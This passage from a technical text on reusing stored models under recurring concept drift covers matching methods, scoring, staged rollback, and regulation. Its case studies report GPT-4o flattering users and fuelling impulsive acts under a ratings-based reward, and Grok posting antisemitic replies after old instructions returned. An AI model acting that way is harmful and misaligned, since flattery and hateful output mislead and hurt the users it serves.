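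A store's deletion rule determines whether a model is still available when its concept returns after a long absence. In CPF and ECPF, a model receives f points when it enters the store and another f each time the system reuses it. It loses one point at every drift that passes without reuse, and the system deletes it at zero. With the usual setting of f = 15, the system deletes a model after 15 drifts if it never reuses it.

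An unused model loses a point with each alarm, however much time has passed. In one of Anderson and colleagues' tests, a detector raised about 1,050 alarms during 400 real drifts. At that rate, an unused model would lose its 15 points in about six real drifts. A filter with an overly sensitive detector could therefore discard its model of the autumn campaign before the next autumn.

Other deletion rules also disadvantage rare concepts. When their store is full, Wu and colleagues remove the context that has gone unused the longest. Sripirakas and Pears multiply each model's accuracy by the number of times it has been the best choice since it entered the store, and delete the model with the lowest product. A model that has not been the best choice since it was stored therefore scores zero, whatever its accuracy. Engineers should exempt entries for rare but dangerous conditions from automatic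 deletion.

### Matching by data or by predictions

RCD chooses a stored model by comparing inputs. When its drift detector gives a warning, the system starts collecting new cases in a buffer. If the warning becomes an alarm, it uses a multivariate statistical test to compare the buffer with the data sample stored with each past model. It reuses the model whose sample passes the test, or trains a new one if none does.

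In a common form of the nearest-neighbour test, the program pools the two samples and finds each case's closest neighbours. If the samples are the same size and come from the same distribution, about half of those neighbours belong to the other sample. If far fewer do, the distributions differ.

The test typically fails when the correct answers change but the inputs do not. If summer invoices look just like spring invoices, for example, the test accepts the spring model even though its rule is now wrong. In the experiments described below, RCD reached 79.0% accuracy on STAGGER, an artificial stream whose concepts differ only in their labelling rule. ECPF, which compares predictions with labels, reached 99.7%.

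CPF also collects a buffer, of at least 60 labelled cases, and then goes through these steps:

1. It tests the stored models on the buffer, starting with the oldest, and reuses the first one that gets at least 95% right.
2. If none does, it trains a new model on every second case in the buffer.
3. It compares the new model's errors with those of the stored models on the remaining cases. If a stored model agrees with the new one on at least 95% of them, CPF reuses it.
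4. Otherwise, it finishes training the new model on the remaining cases and uses that.

The third step allows a match even when the task is so noisy that no model could reach 95% accuracy. But with a buffer of 60 cases, the step uses only 30 comparisons. Two models that agree on 90% of all mail would agree on at least 29 of them, and so pass, about 18% of the time. A larger buffer makes these chance matches less likely but delays the decision.

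In Anderson and colleagues' comparison, CPF was significantly more accurate than RCD on seven of eight artificial streams. RCD was more accurate on the eighth, RandomRBF, where the classes form many overlapping clusters. CPF was more accurate on two of the five real data sets, about equal on two and less accurate on one. It took less than a tenth of RCD's time on four of those five.

Anderson, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams*, changed the design so that the system no longer has to settle on one model straight after a drift. ECPF works as follows:

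1. During a warning, it stops training and collects labelled cases in a buffer. If the warning passes, it resumes training.
2. If the warning becomes an alarm, it saves the better of the two models it has been running.
3. It tests every stored model on the buffer and copies the most accurate one. It also trains a new model on the buffer.
4. It then trains the copy and the new model side by side on each labelled case. Users receive the predictions of whichever has been more accurate since the alarm.
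5. At the next alarm, it again saves the better of the two, merges similar models and updates the points.

The published ECPF algorithm chooses which model to reuse based on accuracy on the buffer, and uses the comparison of errors for merging. The paper's abstract instead describes finding the model to reuse by comparing its classifications with those of a new model.

The new model limits the harm from a wrong match. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ECPF is at least as accurate as a system that starts again after every drift. That is nearly right, but the choice in step 4 depends on accuracy over the whole period since the alarm, so a copy that did well on the first thousand messages will stay in use for a while after the new model has started to outperform it.

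ECPF was compared with several other systems. Diversity Pool also stores old models, choosing ones that differ from one another as much as possible. Adaptive Random Forest is an ensemble of decision trees that replaces outdated trees and does not store old ones. Each artificial stream had 400 abrupt changes, 2,500 cases apart, among three to five concepts that returned in a fixed order. The table gives prequential accuracy in per cent, averaged over 30 runs.

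| Stream | ECPF | CPF | RCD | Diversity Pool | Adaptive Random Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal | 82.2 | 78.2 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 69.9 |
| CIRCLES | 93.4 | 93.3 | 90.8 | 92.5 | 94.9 |
| LED | 72.1 | 70.8 | 65.4 | 64.3 | 61.8 |
| RandomRBF | 83.1 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 83.7 | 89.4 |
| STAGGER | 99.7 | 98.3 | 79.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

ECPF had the best overall ranking, but Adaptive Random Forest, which stores no past models, beat it on two of the five streams, by more than six points on RandomRBF. The forest took roughly 8 to 40 times as long to run as ECPF. On eight real data sets, the forest was generally the most accurate and ECPF came second, never more than 4% behind. Diversity Pool was never as accurate as ECPF there. The real data sets did not reliably contain returning concepts, so these results mainly show that ECPF is fast and does little harm when there may be no past concept to reuse.

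The drift detector mattered as much as the matching. On RandomRBF, ECPF reached 88.0% when the experimenters raised an alarm exactly 60 cases after each change. It reached 83.1% with HDDM-A, the detector used for ECPF's figures in the table, and 77.2% with another detector that raised twice as many alarms as there were changes. On CIRCLES, where successive concepts are often similar, HDDM-A raised only 167 alarms for the 400 changes. ECPF searches its store only after an alarm, so for most of those changes it could not have recalled the right model.

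### Fingerprints and probabilities

A single measure may not distinguish two concepts. Two stored filters with opposite rules for invoices could have the same error rate on a week's mail if each misclassifies a different half. FiCSUM, the method in *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information*, therefore describes each concept with a long list of statistics, called a fingerprint.

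FiCSUM computes a fingerprint from a window of recent labelled cases. It splits the window into sequences of numbers, one for each input and one each for the correct labels, the model's predictions, its errors and the distances between errors. It then calculates the same statistics, such as the mean and variance, for every sequence. With ten inputs and twelve statistics, the fingerprint has 12 × (10 + 4) = 168 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1.

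FiCSUM weights each of the 168 numbers in a fingerprint, then measures the similarity of two fingerprints by the cosine of the angle between them. It uses weights because most of the numbers may be irrelevant. For example, message length should count for little if it varies at random from week to week. FiCSUM learns from the stream which statistics differ between concepts and increases their weights. According to Gunasekara and colleagues, irrelevant statistics could still reduce the performance of the first version, from 2021, and a later version added a data structure for selecting the relevant ones.

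The system compares each new window with the fingerprint of the current concept and suspects drift when the similarity drops. It then compares the window with every stored fingerprint, using each stored model's predictions to fill in the sequences that depend on a model. This lets it detect a change in the labels alone, because a model with the wrong rule for invoices makes many errors even if the invoices look the same. If no stored concept is similar enough, the system starts a new one. The method needs labels without delay.

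FiCSUM still searches its store only after detecting drift, so it can miss a returning concept that barely lowers the current model's accuracy. Suppose campaign A comes back for foreign invoices only. The summer filter's accuracy drops from 96% to 94%, too little to trigger the detector, so a stored filter that would get 98% right stays unused. Conversely, the detector can report a change even though the matching procedure selects the current model as the best fit.

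Halstead, Koh and colleagues (2022) address both problems in *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* by merging detection and matching into one procedure. After every labelled case, their system, SELeCT, estimates the probability that each stored concept is the current one. It also estimates the probability that the current concept is new, which it represents with a background entry built from the latest cases.

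Each estimate is the product of a prior probability and a likelihood. The prior is based on how often this concept has followed the current one. The likelihood is based on fingerprints. While a concept is active, SELeCT records how similar its fingerprint usually is to recent windows. If the usual similarity for campaign A is 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a present similarity of 0.91 makes it unlikely that A has returned.

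Suppose the filter is using its model for campaign B, and in the past A has followed B three times and C has followed it once. If B is ending, the prior is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for C. With likelihoods of 0.2 for A and 0.5 for C, the products are 0.15 and 0.125, so A leads because of its higher prior. If further mail lowers A's likelihood to 0.1, its product falls to 0.075 and C leads. SELeCT gives every concept a minimum prior, so it can still recognise a transition that has not occurred before.

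If SELeCT switched to the most probable concept after every message, noise would make it jump between models, and each jump would train a model on the wrong concept. It therefore switches only when another concept's average probability over a recent window exceeds the current concept's by a margin. The Hoeffding bound, a statistical inequality, sets this margin, which is larger for shorter windows. If SELeCT switches to the background entry, it adds that entry to the store. It merges two entries when the correlation between their probabilities is above 0.95.

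Halstead and colleagues tested variants of SELeCT without each of these parts. Matching became significantly worse when the system switched to the most probable concept at every step, and also when duplicates were left in the store. SELeCT performed almost as well when up to a quarter of the changes between concepts were random, so the prior seems to do little harm when the pattern is unreliable. Continuous selection requires the system to evaluate every entry for every case, although Halstead and colleagues report time and memory use similar to that of existing methods.

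### Predicting the next return

SELeCT's prior is a simple forecast of which concept comes next. Earlier systems forecast this with a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of each next concept based only on the current one. Abad and Menasalvas describe a method by Yang and colleagues that uses such a table to choose the most probable concept from its history.

GraphPool (2018) keeps a store of concepts, which it updates after every batch, and a Markov chain of the transitions between them. According to Gunasekara and colleagues, it summarises each batch by the correlations among its inputs, compares that summary with the stored ones using a statistical test, and merges concepts that the test does not distinguish. It uses the recorded transitions when making predictions.

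A chain of this kind can miss a regular pattern. If campaigns follow the order A, B, A, C and then repeat, B follows A half the time and C follows A the other half. The table therefore gives each a probability of 50%, even though the last two campaigns together determine the next one. Using longer sequences solves this but takes more data, and many systems will have gone through only a few dozen changes.

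PEARL (2022) stores outdated individual trees from a forest instead of whole models. After a drift, it searches for sets of trees that became outdated together in the past. After enough replacements, it switches from this exact search to a faster probabilistic model of which tree replaces which. That model saves memory by approximate counting, which discards rare events, so it probably works better for common transitions than for unusual ones.

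ProSeed (2016) predicts when the next drift will happen but not which concept will follow. It learns patterns in how often drifts occur and passes its forecast to a drift detector. In its developers' tests, it outperformed detectors without forecasts on streams where those patterns recurred. Nacre (2021) also predicts the timing, using the lengths of earlier intervals between drifts, and gets its trees from PEARL, so it can begin adapting before errors accumulate.

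Such a forecast can improve predictions on the first batch after a past concept returns. A system that waits for labels has to predict that batch with the model it was already using. A wrong forecast leads to poor predictions on a batch that the current model would have handled well. SELeCT reduces this risk by treating the forecast as one part of the evidence, so new labels can outweigh it.

### Matching before the labels arrive

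If labels take a month to arrive, a system that chooses among stored filters by their errors recalls the right one a month late. Several methods therefore compare unlabelled data. REDLLA (2012) groups cases into clusters and measures how far the current clusters lie from those of earlier concepts. UClust (2020) also uses clusters and needs no labels to detect drift or recognise a returning concept.

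ESCR (2021) monitors the model's confidence in its predictions. If confidence changes significantly, ESCR compares the distribution of recent confidence scores with the stored ones. Gunasekara and colleagues report that ESCR beat REDLLA and RCD on some artificial data but did poorly when the data contained irrelevant inputs.

Gama and Kosina designed a method for settings where labels arrive late. It pairs each stored model with a referee, a second model that learns which kinds of cases the first tends to get right. After a drift, the system runs the referees on new cases and reuses the model whose referee rates it highest, provided that rating passes a threshold. Sripirakas and Pears set this threshold at 80% in their tests of the method.

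All these methods fail when the correct answers change but the inputs stay the same. Invoices from campaigns A and B may form the same clusters and give the filter the same confidence. The spring model's referee learned that the model is reliable on invoices, which was true in spring, so it will recommend the model for the same invoices in summer.

Matching without labels works better when something measurable causes the concept to change. Moreira dos Reis and colleagues (2018) built the insect sensor that Gunasekara and colleagues cite. It identifies mosquitoes by their wing-beat frequency, which changes with temperature. Their method takes an unlabelled sample and finds the most similar known context from training, even if the proportions of the species have changed greatly. This matters because at dusk, when one species is most active, a simple comparison of inputs could mistake a change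 in the mix of species for a change in temperature.

A spam filter also has some evidence of this kind, such as the date, the sending servers and the wording of the messages. The engineer can use any of these to pick a stored model to try, and even a few dozen quickly labelled messages can then confirm or rule out that choice. The engineer should label the kinds of messages that the stored models classify differently, because messages they all classify the same way don't show which model fits best.

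### Scoring the matching

Accuracy alone does not reveal whether a system recognises its old concepts. FiCSUM's developers measure this directly, using streams in which the experimenters know the true context of every case. For each pair of model and context, the recall rate is the share of the context's cases that the model handled, and precision is the share of the model's cases that came from the context. The F1 measure combines the two and simplifies to

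F1 = 2 × shared cases / (the model's cases + the context's cases).

Suppose a test stream has 600 messages from campaign A and 400 from campaign B, and the filter used two models.

| | Campaign A | Campaign B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Model 2 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

For campaign A, model 1 has an F1 of 2 × 500 / (600 + 600) = 0.83, and model 2 has 0.20. For campaign B, model 1 has 0.20, and model 2 has 2 × 300 / (400 + 400) = 0.75. The context F1 (C-F1) averages the highest F1 for each context, which gives (0.83 + 0.75)/2 = 0.79. Each context counts equally, so failing to recognise a rare campaign lowers the score as much as failing to recognise a common one.

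A system can score well above zero on C-F1 without doing any matching. If it uses one model for a whole stream of N equally long contexts, it scores 2/(N + 1), which is 0.29 for six contexts and 0.67 for two. If it instead detects every change perfectly but always trains a new model, and each context occurs three times for equally long periods, the best model for each context covers a third of it and the score is 0.5. Evaluators should calculate both figures for the stream at hand before judging a reported score.

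Halstead and colleagues give C-F1 scores for seven streams in which each context occurs three times.

| Stream | One model throughout | RCD | CPF | FiCSUM | SELeCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects (AQS) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Insects (AQT) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Spoken digits | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Survey answers | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
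| STAGGER | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Random trees | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Simulated air quality | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

RCD scores about the same as a single model or lower on every stream. CPF is mostly close to 0.5, the score of a perfect detector with no memory. Only FiCSUM and SELeCT beat both the single model and the perfect detector on every stream, SELeCT by a wide margin. SELeCT also copes better with gradual change. When the transition between random-tree concepts was spread over 2,500 cases instead of being abrupt, FiCSUM's score fell from 0.59 to 0.40 and SELeCT's from 0.95 to 0.87. SELeCT's developers produced these results, and they chose its settings on two of the seven data sets, the spoken digits and the survey answers.

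Better matching often improved classification only slightly. Halstead and colleagues measure classification by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the correct labels and 1 for perfect agreement. On the first insect stream, CPF's C-F1 was far below SELeCT's, but its kappa was 0.92, close to SELeCT's 0.94. On the spoken digits, CPF had the higher kappa, at 0.87 against 0.85. The gain was larger for the random trees, where SELeCT reached a kappa of 0.50 and FiCSUM 0.35, and it remained clear when the experimenters made those trees deeper and so harder to learn. This fits the calculation from learning curves, in which reusing a stored model helps only if relearning is slow.

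A decision tree that never discarded what it had learned or reused a stored model had a higher kappa than RCD on five of the seven streams and than CPF on three, though some of the differences were small. A team testing a model store should therefore also compare it with an ordinary model that has no store.

C-F1 also penalises a system for sensibly using one model for two contexts that need the same rule. If the contexts are equally long, the system scores only 0.67 on each. Before scoring, the evaluator should combine contexts whose models work equally well on each other's data, which the cross-period table can show.

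### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Wu and colleagues' system, published in October 2026, needs no separate matching step because it already gives more weight to the stored contexts that did best on the last labelled batch. This takes up to 15 runs of the foundation model per batch, or up to 29 when the system also has to decide where to store a finished segment. As in SELeCT, the choice can change with every batch and doesn't depend on an alarm, but this system needs no fingerprint. With neural networks, designers can make a similar saving in storage by keeping small add-on modules, known as adapters, instead of whole models.

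Wu and colleagues also give a reason not to expect too much of merging. In one of their tests, which used fixed-length segments that did not line up with the changes, a simpler pool of stored snapshots was as accurate as their system. Merging still kept the store smaller than saving every segment would have.

In some applications, the operator knows when the concept changes because the operator changes it. A mail provider might decide in March that unsolicited newsletters count as spam and reverse the decision in June. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) presents a method that analyses a known rule change like this to work out which old labels it affects, so nobody has to infer the drift from later errors. Such a system can store each model under the version of the rule it was trained for. When the provider restores the earlier definition, the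 system can load the matching model by version number before the first message arrives.

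## Putting an earlier model back into service

A stored model that loads in seconds and fits recent cases may still fail with the current inputs, rules and software, which engineers may have changed many times since it was last in use. A team should therefore bring an earlier model back in stages, first checking what has changed, then running the model without acting on its predictions, and then giving it a small share of real traffic. Before the model reaches any user, the team should also decide under what conditions to switch back and how often the system may switch models.

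### Checking what has changed around the model

Each entry in the store should list everything its model relied on. The table gives hypothetical examples of changes that could break the spam filter's spring model.

| Part of the system | What has changed since spring | Effect on the spring model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Engineers now measure message length in words, not characters | Every message counts as very short |
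| Threshold | Spam makes up a smaller share of the mail | More of the blocked messages are genuine |
| Tools | The service that rates senders now uses a scale of 0 to 100, not 0 to 1 | Nearly every sender counts as trustworthy |
| Policy | The provider now accepts newsletters that users signed up for | The model blocks mail that the policy allows |
| Surrounding code | Another program now removes attachments before the filter runs | The model no longer receives the fake invoices it learned to catch |

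The threshold can be wrong even if the model still separates spam from genuine mail as well as it did before. Suppose the spring model catches 95% of spam and blocks 1% of genuine mail. If half of 1,000 messages are spam, it blocks 475 spam messages and 5 genuine ones, so about one in a hundred blocked messages is genuine. If only 5% are spam, it blocks about 48 spam messages and 10 genuine ones, so about one in six blocked messages is genuine.

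A list of dependencies includes only what somebody thought to write down. The team should therefore also store a few hundred old messages with the decisions the system made on them, and run the messages through the current system from arrival to delivery. If the new decisions differ from the stored ones, some part of the system has changed.

If the decisions match, the old behaviour is back, including any faults that engineers have since corrected. They may have retrained the live filter after it let through a new kind of payment fraud, and the spring model won't have that correction. The team can check for these faults quickly by keeping a list of them, each with a test message. It should run all these tests on a copy of the model, as ECPF does when it reuses one, so that a failed trial leaves the stored original unchanged.

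### Running the model unseen

In a shadow run, both models process every message, but users get only the live model's decisions. The system records what the earlier model would have done. If the earlier model can also take actions, such as sending replies or calling other programs, engineers must disable those actions or the system will perform them twice.

Some labels will be missing in a biased way. When the live filter blocks a genuine invoice, the user doesn't see it and can't report the mistake, so the records won't show that the spring model would have been right to deliver it. The team can correct for this by labelling a random sample of the messages on which the two models disagree.

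A shadow run also can't show how people would respond to the model's output. This matters little for a spam filter but a great deal for a chatbot, because a user who gets a different first answer would write a different second message.

### How many labelled cases a trial needs

Suppose the spring model is 90% accurate on current mail and the live model 85%. The team wants a test with at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when none exists. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. If each model gets its own random sample of messages, the number needed per model is

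n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The middle bracket adds the variances of the two models' right-or-wrong scores. The difference to detect is 0.05. The whole trial requires about 1,370 labelled messages.

Scoring both models on the same messages usually takes far fewer messages, because neither model can score higher just by getting an easier sample. Only messages that exactly one model gets right affect the measured difference in accuracy. Let b be the share that only the spring model gets right and c the share that only the live model gets right, so that b − c = 0.05. The number of messages needed is then about 7.85 × (b + c − 0.05²) / 0.05², where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, calculated before rounding those two values.

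| How the errors overlap | Only spring model right | Only live model right | Labelled messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models never fail on the same message | 15% | 10% | 780 |
| Their errors are unrelated | 13.5% | 8.5% | 680 |
| They share many errors | 7.5% | 2.5% | 310 |
| They share nearly all errors | 5.5% | 0.5% | 180 |

Even in the first row, the trial needs fewer labels than the 1,370 required for separate samples. Filters trained on similar mail tend to fail on the same hard messages, so a real trial will probably resemble one of the last two rows. McNemar's test is the standard test for paired results of this kind.

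These numbers hold only if the cases are independent, but spam often arrives in near-identical copies. If each message comes in 20 copies and a filter's results on the copies have a correlation of 0.2, the trial needs 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as many messages. Keeping only one copy of each message is simpler than enlarging the trial.

Two common shortcuts make the result unreliable. The first is to test for significance repeatedly during the trial and stop at the first positive result. With five tests, this raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. The team should instead fix the number of cases in advance or use a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks. The second shortcut is to reuse the messages that led the system to pick this model from the store. The team should exclude them, because the model that scores best among twelve similar ones on a single batch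 does so partly by luck.

A trial of several hundred messages may outlast the campaign, since the visits in the earlier worked example were only 500 messages long. But large differences show up quickly. With separate samples, about 30 messages per model are enough to tell 90% from 60%, the gap after the first batch in that example. Trials take longer when the models perform similarly, but then the delay does little harm.

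If fraudulent payment requests make up 1% of mail, a sample of 680 messages contains only about seven of them, so the team has to test rare cases like these separately.

### Exposing a few users, and switching back

In the next stage, real users get the earlier model's decisions, at first for a small share of the mail. If the spring model handles 5% of the mail, telling 90% accuracy from 85% takes about 6,100 labelled messages in total, compared with 1,370 when the two models split the mail equally. Operators should therefore compare accuracy in the shadow run and use this stage to check for complaints, delays and conflicts with other software. It is best to assign each user to one model, because a person who gets both will find the filter erratic.

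A trial on a small share of users can still reach many people. OpenAI's 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so a trial on 1% of them would have reached five million.

Before the trial, the team should set a numerical limit for switching back and write it down. For the spam filter, the limit might be ten more errors than the live model on the last 200 labelled messages, or a single missed payment request above a certain amount. Since labels arrive late, the team also needs a limit that works without them. If the filter suddenly blocks three times its usual share of mail, the system can switch back within minutes and someone can investigate afterwards.

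Switching back is safe only if the other model still works. The team should keep it running on all mail during the trial and for some time afterwards, which also continues the paired comparison.

Without a limit on switching, a system that compares models after every batch will often switch by chance. For example, two filters might be equally accurate but disagree on 10% of messages, with exactly one of them right each time. If the system adopts whichever filter made fewer errors on the last batch of 100, it will switch after about 44% of batches. If it switches only when the other filter made at least seven fewer errors, it will switch after about 2%. This stricter rule also delays the switch when the other filter really is better. If that filter is more accurate by five percentage points, it will reach the required lead in roughly one batch in three, so the switch will take about three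 batches.

Two further safeguards are a minimum time in service for each model after a switch and a monthly limit on switches, beyond which a person has to decide. If a system keeps reaching the limit, it may have stored a model that mixes two concepts, or the current data may reflect a new concept that no stored model fits.

### OpenAI's two returns to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over 24 and 25 April. The new version was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

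By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

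Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

The trial on users was also weak because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update's training had used as a new reward. OpenAI believes this reward helped cause the problem, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The same preference could raise the update's ratings in the trial, so those ratings couldn't reveal the problem.

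The rollback worked under favourable conditions. The earlier version had been serving the same users only days before, so little around it could have changed. Because the update had combined several intended improvements, including better use of memory and fresher data, the rollback probably removed them all.

In August 2025, by contrast, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because users preferred its behaviour. It had removed the model from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5, many users objected, and within days paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o again alongside GPT-5. Nothing suggested that an earlier concept had returned or that GPT-4o was more accurate. The objections were good evidence of what users wanted, but whether the model was good for them is a separate question, and favourable reactions from users had been a poor guide to that in April.

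### Grok's old instructions

Old behaviour can also return without anyone choosing it. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code change upstream of the chatbot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had unexpectedly added instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use.

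Some of those instructions told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people, so when a thread contained hate speech, Grok continued in the same tone. xAI says it found the responsible lines through experiments, including ablations, which test a system with parts removed. The change had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the chatbot.

xAI also said that the underlying language model had played no part in the fault. Its standard procedure was to test each new model alone and then again when connected to Grok. Tests that start when a new model arrives can easily miss an old prompt that enters through a change to other code. The team has to rerun them whenever any part of the system changes, and the tested version has to include the prompt.

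xAI's account calls for some caution. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the non-profit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that changing a system prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update. Because the new and old instructions both took effect within a few days, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

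### Knight Capital's old trading code

The most expensive of these cases involved conventional software. In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August that year, its order router traded 397 million shares by mistake in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

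The error began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that the order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop once an order was filled.

In July 2012, Knight installed code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight's procedures did not require anyone to check the work. On 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades.

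Knight had several chances to catch the fault. From about 8 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop the orders. It also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned.

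While the orders were still going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. This deliberate rollback made matters worse because it restored a version whose inputs had changed meaning. Testing the old version on current orders would have revealed the problem, but staff were working on a live system without a plan.

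Knight had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that desk's system and checklist but did not review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders or rely on stale data.

In the April rollback, OpenAI knew which version it was restoring and when, but it had difficulty recognising that a rollback was needed. In the accidental cases, staff first had to discover that something old was running. A rehearsed rollback helps with the first kind of failure. Preventing the second kind means deleting unused code and prompts from live systems, retesting what remains when its surroundings change, and recording which version produced each output. A store of past models increases the need for these precautions because it deliberately keeps old behaviour available.

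### What regulators say about planned changes

In some fields, the operator also needs approval for changes. In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan with the device, the maker can later make the changes it describes without a new application for each. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised such plans under all three of its main review routes.

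The FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in final form in August. They call for a description of the planned changes, a method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 edition recommends the same three parts and explains them at length. Manufacturers should check the details below against the 2025 wording. FDA guidance is not binding, but the law behind these plans is, and a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law.

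Under the 2024 text, the maker should state whether software or people will carry out each change, how often changes will occur, and whether they will apply to all devices or only some. It should also describe the conditions that justify local changes. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes and suggests that makers set boundaries for them. Tests should compare each modified device with both the original version and the last modified version, against criteria fixed in advance. The maker should not implement a change that fails those tests unless it can resolve the failure. Rollback appears in an appendix, as a question about whether there will be criteria or a plan for resetting devices to an earlier version.

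One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor that raises an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. Under the agreed plan, its maker may retrain the model to reduce false alarms as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. If the new model turns out to predict instability in advance, the maker needs to submit a new application before advertising this, because the plan did not cover prediction.

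How this applies to a device that switches among stored versions has to be inferred. Suppose a hospital's monitor uses one model during the influenza season and another for the rest of the year. The plan would probably have to specify both models or the rule for creating them, the evidence that triggers a switch, and the limit on switching. Comparing each change with the last version also takes more work as more models are stored, since four models allow twelve different switches. A maker also cannot assume that it can freely restore a version the FDA once authorised, because the instructions, staff training and connected equipment may by then match a newer one.

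The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after market release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

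The Act has no separate rule for switching among stored models. A tool for screening job applications might use one fixed model during graduate recruitment and another at other times. Such a tool does not clearly "continue to learn", so Article 43(4) may not cover it. But the definition in Article 3(23) seems to give a similar result if the initial assessment covered both models and the rule for choosing between them. A model added a year later is harder to classify, unless the documentation already specified how the provider would train, test and admit new models.

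Providers have more time to settle this than the original Act allowed. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

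Those duties include automatic logging under Article 12, partly to help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. Article 12 does not explicitly require the log to name the model that produced each decision. But if a system switches among models, no one could tell from the log without that information whether the system had followed its approved plan.

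## Comparing reuse with retraining, windows and continuous updating

Storing old models, matching them to new data and bringing them back safely all take effort, which is wasted if a simpler system would be just as accurate. Two papers from 2026 provide the most useful comparisons. One compares ways of timing retraining, with and without continuous updates. The other compares reusing stored models against sliding windows, a system that starts again after each change, and models that learn continuously.

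### Retraining without a store

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated 3,933 runs of a simple linear classifier that received each correct label right after its prediction. Each artificial stream had 10,000 cases and two classes. From the midpoint onwards, the concept either changed once, changed gradually, or alternated between two versions every 1,000 cases. The system could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream. The old model kept making predictions until the new one was ready, a delay of 11 to 520 cases in the main experiments.

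Dasari compared three retraining policies with never retraining. The first retrained on a fixed schedule, the second when the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeded 27%, and the third when ADWIN raised an alarm. In one set of runs, the model stayed frozen between retrainings. The table gives its accuracy after the midpoint, in per cent.

| Policy | One abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring drift |
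|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error trigger | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN trigger | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
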